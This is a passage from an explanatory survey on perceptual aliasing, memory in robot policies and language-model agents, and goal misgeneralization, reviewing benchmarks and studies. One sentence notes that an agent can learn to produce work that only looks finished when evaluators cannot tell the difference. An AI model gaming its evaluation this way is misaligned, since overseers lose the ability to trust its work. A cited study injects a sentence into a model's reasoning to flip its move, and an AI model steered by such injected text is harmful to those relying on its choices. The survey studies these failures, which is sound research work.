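| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1296 | 2428 |

In five of the six tasks, robots given two frames did better than robots given one, even with the copying problem. Removing the history would therefore be a poor remedy, because the robots need it to work out their speed. The results also show that a designer can miss the problem by judging an agent on how well it predicts recorded actions. On Hopper, the remedy without the further penalty had about ten times the prediction error of ordinary imitation but earned more than twice the reward. Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement yet when the robots had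 to work from images.

Other remedies look for the true causes of the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues train one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, so that ten inputs don't require 1024 separate networks. They then test different subsets by comparing the rewards of the resulting policies or by asking the expert about situations where the policies disagree. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) instead varies the starting situation to find misleading inputs, without using rewards or asking the expert further questions. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to train the network to attend to the same things.

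### Copying an expert who sees more

An expert's actions can also depend on something the student never sees. Suppose two doors look the same. One hides a reward of 2 and the other a penalty of 2, and the reward is equally likely to be behind either. A note on the wall shows which door has the reward, but reading it carries a penalty of 0.5. The expert already knows where the reward is, so it goes straight to the right door and never reads the note.

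A student that imitates this expert sees the same view in every recording, followed by "left" in half of them and "right" in the other half. If it chooses left with probability p and right with probability q, its average training loss is −½ log p − ½ log q, which is lowest when p and q are both 1/2. Giving any probability to reading the note would reduce p or q and increase the loss.

| Behaviour | Average reward |
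|---|---|
| Expert who knows the right door | 2 |
| Read the note, then choose | 1.5 |
| Imitate the expert | 0 |

More recordings wouldn't help, because the student already matches them as closely as it can. The example adapts Poisoned Doors, a task from *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020). The original task has no note. The student can instead enter a code at another door for a guaranteed reward of 1, but it never learns to do this from an expert who doesn't need the code.

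Weihs and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator's policy at each observation is the average of the expert's policies in the states that produce that observation, weighted by how often those states occur in training. An agent that learns from rewards reaches a different compromise. If the left door were correct 80 percent of the time, the imitator would choose left 80 percent of the time and get an average reward of 0.72, while always choosing left would give an average of 1.2.

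An imitator can lose a lot of time this way. In another example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end, and it can see only one square away. The expert knows where the goal is and goes straight there, so a student copying it learns to move left or right at random until it sees an end. If each end is 10 steps away, the student needs 91 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 19 for choosing one direction and turning back if the goal isn't there. In a two-dimensional version of the task, students learned nearly optimal policies from experts with the same range of vision, but did much worse when the expert could see even slightly further.

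Hu and colleagues' robot failed to learn to search for the same reason, and their remedy used rewards to identify useful camera movements. Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, also uses rewards, but only where imitation is unreliable. It trains an extra policy purely by imitation and measures the distance d between that policy's choice and the expert's. The student's training then gives imitation a weight of exp(−αd), where α is a setting, and gives learning from rewards the remaining weight. If the extra policy can only guess between two doors, d is log 2, or about 0.69, and with α set to 5, imitation gets a weight of about 0.03. Where the extra policy reproduces the expert's action, d is near 0 and the student learns almost entirely by imitation.

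In Poisoned Doors, agents trained with methods based on ADVISOR earned a reward of 1, the most an agent can expect without knowing the right door. Agents trained only by imitation earned −0.59. Those trained only on rewards earned 0, because an agent is unlikely to enter the right code by chance. ADVISOR's advantage was less consistent in realistic indoor simulations. Agents trained with it reached a target position in 88 percent of trials, compared with 79 percent for agents trained only on rewards. When agents had to find an object, those trained with ADVISOR learned faster, but by the end of training they succeeded slightly less often than those trained only on rewards, at 30 percent compared with 32 percent.

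### Treating one's own choices as evidence

An agent can also mislead itself even if it models the expert perfectly. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one, so someone who sees the expert open box 1 can conclude that the prize is there.

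Now suppose a sequence model that has learned to predict the expert's actions and their results has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of 1/2 and picks one at random, say box 1. If it then treats this choice as evidence of where the prize is, as it would treat the expert's choice, it predicts success with probability 1, although the true probability is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

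The difference between observing an action and choosing one appears in how the model should update its probabilities. Let θ be the hidden state, a the action and o the observation that follows. After watching an expert, the probability of θ is proportional to

P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a).

After choosing the action itself, without knowing θ, the probability is proportional to

P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

The middle factor, P(a | θ), is the probability that the expert takes action a in state θ. It is evidence about θ only if the hidden state influenced the choice. Ortega and colleagues write an action the agent chooses as do(a), the standard notation for an intervention, which sets a variable from outside instead of letting its usual causes determine it. The agent can therefore learn about θ from the effects of its own actions, but not from having taken them.

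Self-delusion can outweigh real evidence. Suppose the delivery robot is equally likely to be in either of two look-alike halls. Recorded drivers, who knew which hall they were in, kept left 90 percent of the time in the first and right 90 percent of the time in the second. The robot happens to keep left three times. If it counts its own choices as evidence, the odds that it is in the first hall become 9³ to 1, or 729 to 1. It then sees a sign that is three times as likely in the second hall, but this only reduces the odds to 243 to 1. If it had ignored its own choices, the sign would have made the second hall three times as likely as the first.

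The model's predictions about the expert are correct, but the error arises when the model applies them to its own actions. This error disappears if the agent can observe the hidden state, and it matters less when observations nearly reveal that state. The copycat problem is different because it occurs when a policy relies on the wrong pattern in its training data.

Language models also generate text and then condition on it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested how easily a sentence inserted into a model's reasoning could change its next move in a grid task. The sentence was an instruction to double-check, followed by a statement that the model's second choice was the correct move. In the cases analysed, the model always switched if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and switched 62.5 percent of the time if that probability was at least 0.95.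 The parallel to self-delusion is loose, because the sentence was worded as the result of a fresh look at the grid, and the model may have treated it as a correction.

Ortega and colleagues show that training can teach a sequence model to treat its own actions differently from data that comes from outside. The model learns from outside data through factual error signals, which compare its predictions with what happened. It learns which actions to take through counterfactual error signals, which are based on what the expert would have done instead. For example, if the model opens a box at random, a teacher who knows where the prize is can name the box the expert would have opened. The teacher's answer doesn't depend on the model's choice, so the model doesn't learn to treat that choice as a clue to where the prize is.

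Ordinary recordings don't contain such answers, because they show only the expert's own actions. The correction also doesn't teach the model to look for missing information. At the two doors, it would still ignore the note and guess, but it would no longer be certain of its guess.

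## Do today's robots and language-model agents make these errors?

Robots in recent laboratory tests make these errors. Without memory, they keep scooping beans after the third scoop, lift the wrong cup, or move back and forth between two steps of a task. A suitable memory prevents many of these failures, but an unsuitable one can fail to help or even make the robot perform worse. There is much less evidence about language-model agents, and it points less clearly to aliasing.

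### Why many robots act on the current image

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Designers usually start with a network already trained on images and text from the internet, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. Most of the experiments below use π0.5, a later version of the π0 policy that Hu and colleagues used for grasping.

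Many of these models receive only the latest images. Osterberg and colleagues point out that processing every earlier frame at each step would slow the robot down. A longer history also gives a model trained by imitation more misleading patterns to copy. Older tests gave designers little reason to accept these drawbacks. Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *RoboMME* that policies without memory do well on most robot benchmarks, because the scene usually shows how much of the task is done. For example, if one block is already in the box, the robot can see that it should fetch the next one.

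This stops working when a step leaves little visible trace. A table may look the same before and after the robot wipes it, and a bowl with two scoops of beans looks much like a bowl with three. The robot may then repeat the step or skip it.

### Repeated scoops and wrong cups

Osterberg and colleagues tested four such chores on a real robot arm, with 15 trials for each method. Their system, UniMem, extends π0.5 with a small classifier that detects events such as "poured beans". At each event, the robot saves a short written note and the current camera images. From then on, the network that controls the arm receives the saved notes, along with the images from the last three events.

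They compared the full system with versions that had only the notes, only the images, or neither. They also tested MemER, an earlier design in which a separate planner remembers images and sends written commands to the network that moves the arm. The table gives the percentage of successful trials.

| Chore | No memory | Notes only | Images only | MemER | Notes and images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
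| Measure a hammer with a tape measure | 13 | 53 | 53 | 87 | 87 |
| Put three scoops of beans in a bowl, then put the spoon back | 0 | 27 | 20 | 67 | 93 |
| Remove a bottle and wipe the place where it stood | 0 | 0 | 47 | 13 | 80 |
| Pour beans into whichever of eight cups a person tapped | 7 | 7 | 27 | 7 | 60 |

Without memory, the robot failed in the ways we would expect from aliasing. With the tape measure, it moved back and forth, like the agents that loop in small grid worlds. With the beans, it kept scooping and pouring without ever stopping. It never began to wipe the table, because it confused picking something up with putting it down. In the cup task, it started after the first tap in only 27 percent of trials, because its cue to start disappeared as soon as the person stopped tapping.

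Notes and images helped with different parts of a chore. A note such as "poured beans" helps the robot count, but it doesn't record where the bottle stood, so the robot with only notes wiped in random places. The robot with only images often wiped the right place but sometimes never stopped wiping. In the cup task, the robot with only images tended to miss by one cup, while the robot with only notes did no better than guessing.

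MemER's results show that a memory is of limited use if its contents don't reach the part of the system that acts. Its planner stored images, but the arm received only commands, which described positions with words such as "left", "right" and "center". Three such words could identify at most three of eight cups, so by the limit that Shchendrigin and colleagues give for small memories, the robot would choose correctly at most 37.5 percent of the time. In the bean task, the planner sometimes told the robot to put the spoon down after two scoops. By the time the planner corrected the command, the arm was in an unfamiliar position and did not follow the new command.

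Having some memory clearly helped in these trials, but the smaller differences are less certain. In the cup task, the full system succeeded 9 times and the version with only images succeeded 4 times. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The designers also listed the important events for each chore in advance, so the robot didn't have to discover what was worth remembering.

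Simulated tasks with 25 trials each show more clearly what images and notes contribute. When the robot had to pick up a box and put it down once, π0.5 succeeded 52 percent of the time without memory, 84 percent when it saved an image every six seconds, and 100 percent with UniMem. When the robot had to lift and lower the box three times, it completed an average of 16 percent of the steps with images saved every six seconds and 93 percent with only notes. Images worked better than notes when the robot had to remember which of four plates a box came from. It scored 96 percent with regularly saved images, as well as with UniMem, and 20 percent with only notes.

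### How much of the past a chore requires

A task's memory length measures how far back the robot must look. In *RMBench*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead count the smallest number of past observations that the best policy must keep. The delivery robot needs only one, its view of the sign, however far it drives to the junction.

RMBench has nine simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Five require the robot to remember one past observation. In Put Back Block, for example, it moves a block from its pad to the centre, presses a button and returns the block to the same pad. The other four require it to remember several, such as the outcomes of earlier attempts to put blocks in order. A correct final scene may not be enough in these tasks. According to *Memory Without Curation* (2026), which trains robots on RMBench, Cover Blocks requires the robot to cover and uncover the blocks in the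 right order.

Dai and colleagues group the 16 simulated tasks in RoboMME by what the robot must remember. Counting tasks require it to repeat an action a set number of times, and permanence tasks require it to track objects after containers cover them. Reference tasks require it to identify an object from an earlier event, and imitation tasks require it to reproduce a movement from a video. The robot can face exactly the same scene after two different videos, so it must remember which one it saw.

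Dai and colleagues built 14 versions of π0.5 with different memories and found that none was consistently best. Written subgoals worked well for counting and short tasks, while stored visual features were important for timing and copying movements. These results agree with those of Osterberg and colleagues, who used different robots and tasks.

### Choosing what to keep

Divide-and-Remember, a method by Yu and colleagues, learns which parts of past images to keep through rounds of elimination, like a knockout tournament. A small network compares the image patches in one stretch of the history and keeps half of them, which are then compared with those kept from the neighbouring stretch. Training rewards selections that help the policy reproduce the demonstrated movements, so the method doesn't need a list of important events.

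Yu and colleagues tested several methods on RoboMME, giving each a memory of 64 patches, with 50 episodes per task in each of nine runs. One method, "even frames", fills the memory with four frames spaced evenly through the history. Another, HAMLET, compresses each moment into a learned summary.

| RoboMME tasks | No memory | Even frames | HAMLET | Divide-and-Remember |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 28.8% | 52.7% | 60.0% | 61.2% |
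| Permanence | 17.0% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Reference | 17.2% | 21.3% | 24.1% | 28.5% |
| Imitation | 8.8% | 22.1% | 19.5% | 37.8% |
| Average | 17.9% | 27.9% | 32.2% | 38.6% |

The largest gain came when the robot needed exact visual detail. Divide-and-Remember succeeded 59 percent of the time at retracing a path around some sticks, compared with 10 percent for HAMLET. HAMLET did better, 39 percent to 31 percent, when the robot had to count how often a moving cube reached its target and press a button just as it arrived for, say, the fourth time. A summary that changes at every step can keep a running count more easily than a selection of patches, from which the count has to be reconstructed.

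Adding memory didn't always help. One method kept the image patches whose pixels had changed most, and its average success rate was 17.9 percent, the same as with no memory. Lighting can change many pixels, while an important event such as a button press may change few. In one permanence task, the robot pressed a button while containers came down over some cubes, then had to lift the container that hid a cube of a given colour. Remembering evenly spaced frames reduced success on this task from 22 to 7 percent.

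That harm disappeared when the memory had room for 512 patches, and success with evenly spaced frames rose to 25 percent. Across the whole benchmark, evenly spaced frames then averaged 44.5 percent, close to Divide-and-Remember's 46.4 percent, so careful selection mattered most when memory was scarce. Divide-and-Remember had averaged 50.1 percent with only 256 patches. Yu and colleagues attribute its decline to too little training for the larger memory.

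Giving the selector more patches to choose from could also lower success. Yu and colleagues doubled the pool from 512 to 1024 patches when memory had room for 64, and success on tasks that depend on copying or repeating a motion fell from 47.5 to 36.2 percent. They suggest the important patches become harder to find among so many. They left past actions out of the pool to avoid the problem of imitators copying their own past actions.

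### Tests on a real arm

Yu and colleagues also tested each method on four tasks with a real robot, running ten trials per task. In one task, the robot moved one or two bottles from a basket to a bin. A person sometimes removed a bottle from the bin or added a new one, so the robot couldn't rely on counting the bottles it saw.

| Task | No memory | Even frames | Divide-and-Remember |
|---|---|---|---|
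| Move the right number of bottles | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Find a cube after a person hides it under a cup | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Pick up the two cubes a person picked up earlier | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Retrace a path on a grid | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Total successes in 40 trials | 3 | 22 | 35 |

The researchers checked the videos and robot logs of every failure. In four trials, the robot without memory reached for another bottle after the last one, and in two it stopped one bottle short, so the same policy both repeated and skipped steps. On the cup task, it lifted the wrong cup in all eight of its failures. In eight of its nine failures at retracing a path, it began with the same leftward move whatever the video had shown.

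With even frames, the robot often began a task correctly but failed to finish it. In three of its four failures with the two cubes, it picked up the correct first cube and then went wrong. In four trials on the grid, it made the first two moves correctly and got the third wrong. Divide-and-Remember avoided most of these errors with half as much memory (1024 patches instead of 2048).

### Keeping facts instead of pictures

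A robot can also store the facts it needs instead of images it would have to infer them from. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues test one such system, SimpleARM, in *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). It keeps records such as "the green cube is under this container", the number of completed repetitions, or the order of points on a route. A language model reads the instruction and proposes which records to keep, and vision software fills them in as the robot works. The robot consults a record only when its next step depends on the past, and it finds any remembered object in the current image before reaching for it.

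SimpleARM needs no further training, although the planner and arm controller it builds on were already trained on RoboMME. Zhang and colleagues tested it in simulation on all 16 tasks, with three runs of 50 episodes per task. The table shows some of the results. The last column is for a version of the system that received the correct next step at every stage, which a real robot would not reliably have.

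| RoboMME task | No memory | Even frames | SimpleARM | Correct steps supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cube after its container changes places | 30.7% | 24.4% | 80.0% | 99.2% |
| Retrace a pattern of straight lines | 6.7% | 53.6% | 93.3% | 97.0% |
| Pick up and place a cube a set number of times | 92.7% | 87.3% | 91.3% | 100.0% |
| Move a cube in the same way as in a video | 71.6% | 77.8% | 67.3% | 87.8% |
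| Stop a moving cube at the right moment | 0.0% | 42.0% | 0.0% | 49.7% |
| Insert a peg as in a video | 3.3% | 7.6% | 4.0% | 15.6% |
| Average over all 16 tasks | 32.7% | 44.5% | 67.2% | 84.1% |

Stored facts helped most when a robot had to keep track of which object was which. They didn't help it stop a moving cube, a task that depends on several closely spaced images. For peg insertion, even a perfect list of steps gave a success rate of only 15.6 percent, so the main difficulty there is the movement rather than memory.

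The evidence that repeated picking doesn't need memory is doubtful, because Yu and colleagues list a success rate of only 42.9 percent for π0.5 without memory on the same task. Their average without memory is also lower, at 17.9 percent compared with the other paper's 32.7. Results are therefore best compared only within each paper.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the overall difference between SimpleARM and even frames could have causes besides memory. Their tests of individual records are better evidence of memory's effect. Removing stored routes lowered success by 68 points on the two tasks that required retracing a route. Removing the count of repetitions lowered it by 62 points on a task in which the robot swings a cube back and forth a set number of times. On tasks where the robot kept these records but never used them, removing them changed success by less than one point.

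Deciding when to consult a record is a separate problem. In another test, a vision-language model replaced SimpleARM's fixed rules and decided before every step whether the past was relevant. Average success fell by 11.9 points, and by 3 points even on tasks where the robot had no useful record to consult. Zhang and colleagues found that the robot could act on irrelevant history when it should have chosen its step from the current image.

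Performance also depends on which past frames a robot keeps. A version of π0.5 that remembered the latest 32 frames averaged 31.5 percent, well below the 44.5 percent with evenly spaced frames and slightly below the average with no memory. The latest frames often show nearly the same scene as the current one. They did help the robot stop the moving cube, a task on which this version scored 41.3 percent.

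### When the record itself is wrong

A robot that counts its steps has to detect when each step ends. In the cube-swinging task, SimpleARM succeeded in 82 of 88 episodes when its count was exact and in none of 17 when the count was too low. The bean-scooping robot with only notes also undercounted, because it often moved on before recording the last pour.

Chen and colleagues built a robot policy called Mem-0 to test memory designs. Its planner keeps a description and an image of each completed step. A separate classifier uses the current images, the instruction and recent memory to judge whether a step has ended, and the system moves on only after eight positive judgements. If the classifier is wrong, the planner starts the next step too early or too late and adds a misleading entry to its record. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues found that these errors were the main limit on performance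 and mattered more than the form of the memory. A memory component also helped less when another part of the system already had the same information.

An incorrect record may give the robot no sign that anything is wrong. In one RoboMME task, identical containers hide cubes of different colours and then change places. SimpleARM tracks each container, but if it confuses two of them, its record is still internally consistent. In 44 of its 65 failures on this task, the software had accepted all of its tracks as reliable. An accepted track can still be wrong, but some of those failures may have come from the arm instead.

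Failures on memory tasks don't always come from memory. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) introduces MIKASA-Robo, a set of 32 simulated tasks, and reports a follow-up on a real robot. The robot was reliable when it could see everything, less reliable when the scene changed in plain view, and failed when an object stayed hidden for a long time. The paper concludes that the main limitation is memory, not the robot's body or noise in its perception. The pattern fits that explanation, but a more direct test would be to tell the robot where the hidden object is and check whether the failures disappear.

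The last column of the RoboMME results comes close to such a test. Supplying the correct steps raised average success from 32.7 to 84.1 percent, so the arm could carry out most of the tasks when given them. But the steps also removed the need for the robot to plan, so better memory alone might raise success by less.

### From test tasks to working robots

These tests show that current robot policies can fail because of aliasing, but they don't show how often robots fail this way at work. RoboMME and RMBench use tasks chosen so that the current image isn't enough. A policy without memory that succeeds 18 percent of the time on such tasks could still have a high success rate on a job where the scene shows what remains to be done.

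The tests on real arms also took place in laboratories, on tasks that each robot had practised. The longest tasks in Yu and colleagues' experiments lasted up to four minutes. Osterberg and colleagues note that they haven't tested UniMem on tasks that last tens of minutes or hours, where more similar-looking moments would accumulate and old records might become a burden.

Estimating how often deployed robots make these errors would require logs showing when they repeat or skip a step. Someone would also have to check whether the robot's inputs at those moments matched its inputs at another stage of the job. Without that check, the counts would overstate the problem, because a robot can also repeat a step for good reason, such as picking up a bottle it dropped, or skip one because its gripper slipped.

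### Language-model agents

A language-model agent chooses its next action based on its context, which contains its instructions, earlier messages and the results of its actions. Aliasing can arise when the software running the agent deletes old text to make room, or when a new session begins without a record of the last one. It can also arise when the agent works from screenshots and two screens look alike.

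Suppose an agent has to email ten customers, and the software deletes the record of the first five messages. If the page looks the same before and after the agent sends a message, the agent can't tell whether it has already written to the first customer. It may email that customer again, as the robot added another scoop of beans. It could avoid this by keeping a list outside its context, as Peshkin and colleagues' agents did with their memory bits, or by checking the folder of sent messages.

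An agent can also have the full record and not use it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues observed this in mazes (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026). The agent received a text map with most squares hidden. It could see up to three squares away unless a wall blocked the view, and squares it had seen stayed on the map. The context also included all its earlier positions and moves.

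GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download and run, retraced its steps unnecessarily, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already discovered. Neither more reasoning nor adding the model's earlier reasoning to the context solved these problems. The researchers read the reasoning and found that it was almost always about the next step from the current position and almost never about the moves before it. The larger GPT-OSS-120B also rarely mentioned backtracking.

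The researchers then tried GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time. It didn't run into walls, but it too retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends, and its reasoning showed what they call "tunnel vision". They suspect that the models hadn't been trained on similar problems and that training in mathematics and programming didn't carry over to mazes.

This behaviour resembles that of a memoryless agent, but aliasing in the input can't explain it, because the map showed the dead ends and the context contained the earlier moves. Any confusion must have come from how the model used that information, as it did in the recurrent networks that merged two dead ends although their observations differed. Poor planning could also explain the behaviour. Arghal and colleagues limited the length of each run, even in fully visible mazes, to screen out cases in which the agent got stuck going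 back and forth.

GPT-OSS-20B could still complete a task with several stages when it saw the whole maze. In one set of mazes, it fetched a key, opened a door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The hidden squares therefore seem to matter, but the partly hidden mazes also differed in other ways, and the researchers give no success rates for them. They report only what they saw in initial tests and leave the problem for later work. Their observations concern three models and may not hold for newer ones.

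A more direct test would put an agent in two situations with the same current screen but different histories, so that each calls for a different action. Researchers could run the agent with its full history, with a shortened history, and with a one-line note stating the fact that the shortened history leaves out. If the agent made errors only with the shortened history, the cause would be missing information. If it also failed with the full history but succeeded with the note, it would be failing to find or use information it already had.

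## How does aliasing lead an agent to the wrong goal?

The robot that kept scooping beans was doing the right task but couldn't tell when the task was finished. An agent can also see the right goal and still ignore it, because pursuing another goal earned the same rewards in training. And an agent that sees everything can learn to produce work that only looks finished, if the people who reward it can't tell that work from finished work.

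All three can look like an agent with the wrong goal, but they need different fixes. Better memory can stop the extra scoops, but it can't help an agent determine which of two goals its designers intended, or help an evaluator see what the agent did.

### When the agent cannot recognize its goal

Suppose a robot must put exactly three scoops of beans in a bowl, and the bowl looks the same after one scoop as after two, three or four. A memoryless robot needs a single rule for that view. If the rule is to stop, it stops after one scoop, and if the rule is to scoop, it never stops. If it stops with probability q each time it sees that view, it ends with exactly three scoops with probability q(1 − q)². This probability is highest when q is 1/3, where it is only 4/27, or about 15 percent. At that value of q, the robot stops too early in about 56 percent of runs and adds too many scoops in about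 30 percent.

Some goals require the agent to reach a certain state at some point but don't require it to stop. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) defines such goals as conditions on the sequence of world states and actions. The agent's choices can depend only on what it observes, so it can achieve a goal without knowing it.

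In one of Cifuentes's examples, two of three states look the same, and an agent that acts at random is certain to reach the third, as in the corridor with the moved goal. The third state looks different, so the agent could tell when it had arrived. If all three looked the same, the agent would still be certain to reach the goal, but it couldn't know when to stop or whether to report success.

An agent may even need detailed knowledge of a world in which it can't tell where it is. Cifuentes proves that if an agent is close enough to optimal for a large family of goals about world states, its choices reveal the world's transition probabilities, even when every state looks the same. Suppose we want to know how often a push opens a certain door. We give the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can start with action A, in which case at most k of the next 20 pushes must open the door, or with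 action B, in which case more than k must.

If each push succeeds with probability 0.35, an optimal agent starts with B for every k up to 6 and with A from 7 onwards. We can infer from this switch that the probability is between about 0.33 and 0.38. After its first action, the agent can move at random, because it will eventually reach the door and push it 20 times. It needs to know which outcome is more likely, but not whether it is at the door or has succeeded. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if the agent also had to reach its goals quickly.

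Memory and better sensors are the natural ways to help an agent recognize its goal. The robot can count its scoops, or the designer can put a scale under the bowl. But the count will be wrong if the robot fails to detect a scoop, as the robots in the last section sometimes did. A scale would correct a wrong count, but it only helps with goals that change the weight.

When some doubt remains, the agent has to weigh the two errors. If the penalty is 20 for leaving a table dirty and 1 for another wipe, a robot should wipe again whenever the chance that the table is still dirty is above 5 percent. It will then often wipe a clean table. Someone watching might conclude that it has the wrong goal, although it is pursuing the right one sensibly with poor information.

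### When training does not separate two goals

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and often ignored the coin. This is called goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it were pursuing a proxy goal that coincided with the intended goal in training.

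The problem lies in the rewards, because "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward on every training level. The sensor isn't at fault, since the coin is visible on the screen and a level with the coin at the end looks different from one with the coin halfway along. Training on levels with the coin elsewhere would give the agent a reason to prefer one goal over the other, whereas a sharper image or a longer memory would not.

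At the two look-alike hallway junctions, by contrast, memory helps and more training doesn't. A practical way to tell goal misgeneralization from aliasing is therefore to test whether more varied training or more information at each step removes the error.

The two can overlap inside a network. El Asri and Trischler's recurrent networks merged two places that looked different but called for the same action, and a network trained on CoinRun might similarly stop representing the coin. The agent's behaviour alone doesn't show whether the network has stopped representing the coin or still represents it but doesn't use it.

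### How many telling examples are enough?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies how often training must include situations that separate the intended goal from a proxy. In one task, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". The paper calls a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does badly on the intended goal. In the maze, these are generally levels where the cheese is away from the corner.

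Standard training aims to maximize the average return over the training levels, but in practice it stops a little short of the maximum. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and one level in a thousand is distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. If training only gets within 0.01 of the best average, it may well produce this mouse. In mazes where the cheese is rarely in the corner, the same mouse could lose almost all of the available return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training. They don't prove that it will happen, since that also depends on which policies are easiest for a network to learn.

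They propose training against regret instead. A policy's regret on a level is the best possible return there minus the return the policy gets. Training aims for the policy with the smallest regret when an adversary chooses the levels after seeing the policy. For the mouse that goes to the corner, the adversary would choose only levels where the cheese is elsewhere, raising the loss from 0.001 to as much as 1. A policy within 0.01 of the best by this measure is also within 0.01 of the best possible return in deployment, whatever mix of the available levels it meets there.

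An adversary that chose mazes for low return instead of high regret could keep choosing ones where walls surround the cheese. Every mouse gets a return of 0 in these mazes, so it learns nothing from them. The regret is also 0, because no policy could have done better.

In the experiments, distinguishing levels made up 0.001 to 10 percent of training, with 0 and 100 percent for comparison. The table shows roughly what share standard training needed before agents generalized as intended.

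| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Langosco and colleagues found that 2 percent was enough in CoinRun, but they did not test anything between 0 and 2 percent. How much variety training needs depends on the task, and 1 percent can be too little.

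Two kinds of adversary searched for levels with high regret. The first stored the levels where the agent's regret seemed highest and trained the agent on them repeatedly. The second also made small random changes to those levels, but these changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. With the cheese in the corner, every version of these methods worked when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, a tenth of the share standard training needed. The second adversary succeeded in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000, as long as it could calculate the best possible return on each level exactly.

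That calculation used a program written for each task, which designers won't usually have. The second adversary worked without one, treating the highest return the agent had ever achieved on a level as the best possible. In the keys and chests task, distinguishing levels have many keys but few chests, so the agent rarely got a high return on them by luck. Its regret therefore seemed low, and the second adversary did worse than standard training.

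If training starts with no distinguishing levels, an adversary that only replays levels has none to find. In a further test, the second adversary overcame this problem, but only when its changes could move the cheese out of the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels. If the reward function instead rewards reaching the corner, more varied levels will only teach the mouse to go there more reliably.

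### A visible world can still be ambiguous

When designers can't supply enough varied examples, an agent may do better by treating whatever it hasn't learned as part of the hidden state. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) shows that limited training turns even a fully visible task into a POMDP, called an epistemic POMDP because the hidden part comes from the agent's limited knowledge.

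Many possible worlds fit what the agent experienced in training. Each run of the epistemic POMDP starts by randomly drawing one of these worlds, M, according to its probability given the training data. The full state is the pair (M, s), where s is the ordinary state. The agent observes all of s but never observes M. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy's average return in this POMDP equals its expected return in the real world, provided the agent's initial assumptions about which worlds are likely were sound.

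One test is a guessing game with pictures of clothing. The agent loses 1 point for each wrong guess and must keep guessing until it names the item correctly. The picture determines the answer, so an agent that has fully mastered the game doesn't need to remember anything. But suppose the agent sees a new picture and, given its training, should think the item is 60 percent likely to be a shirt, 30 percent a coat and 10 percent a dress.

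| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | No limit, since 40% of runs never end |
| Guess at random, each label equally often | 2 |
| Guess at random with the best fixed probabilities | 1.7 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat", then "dress" | 0.5 |

The best fixed probabilities are proportional to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, or about 47, 33 and 19 percent. The same rule gives the 2 − √2 in the corridor with the moved goal, where the agent started at one place twice as often as at the other.

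Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent on this game with a deep version of Q-learning. When the agent guessed wrong on a new picture, it kept repeating that guess. Two variants did better on new pictures, one that switched to random guesses after an error and one that moved to the next guess on its list. All three had done equally well on the training pictures, so training scores did not reveal the difference.

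The best action under this kind of uncertainty may be one that is never best in training. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo and feed them. It can read a map that shows where the otters are, or look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95 percent of the time. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so standard training teaches it to rely on the map. But if it misreads one in five maps of new zoos, it would do better to look through the windows. The delivery robot that waits for help at a junction makes a similar choice.

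The coin game allows an agent to keep both goals open in this way. It could touch the coin first and, if the level didn't end, run on to the right-hand side. But an agent can only adapt if it can observe that its first guess was wrong. If the level looked the same whether or not the agent had earned the reward, the agent would again have a goal it can't recognize.

Computing the best policy for an epistemic POMDP is infeasible for most tasks, so Ghosh and colleagues tested an approximation called LEEP. It trains four policies on overlapping random selections of the training levels and penalizes each for differing from their combined policy. For each action, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. An action that only one policy favours therefore keeps a good chance of being chosen. For example, if three policies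 go left with probability 0.9 and the fourth goes right with probability 0.9, the combined policy goes each way half the time, whereas a plain average would go left 70 percent of the time.

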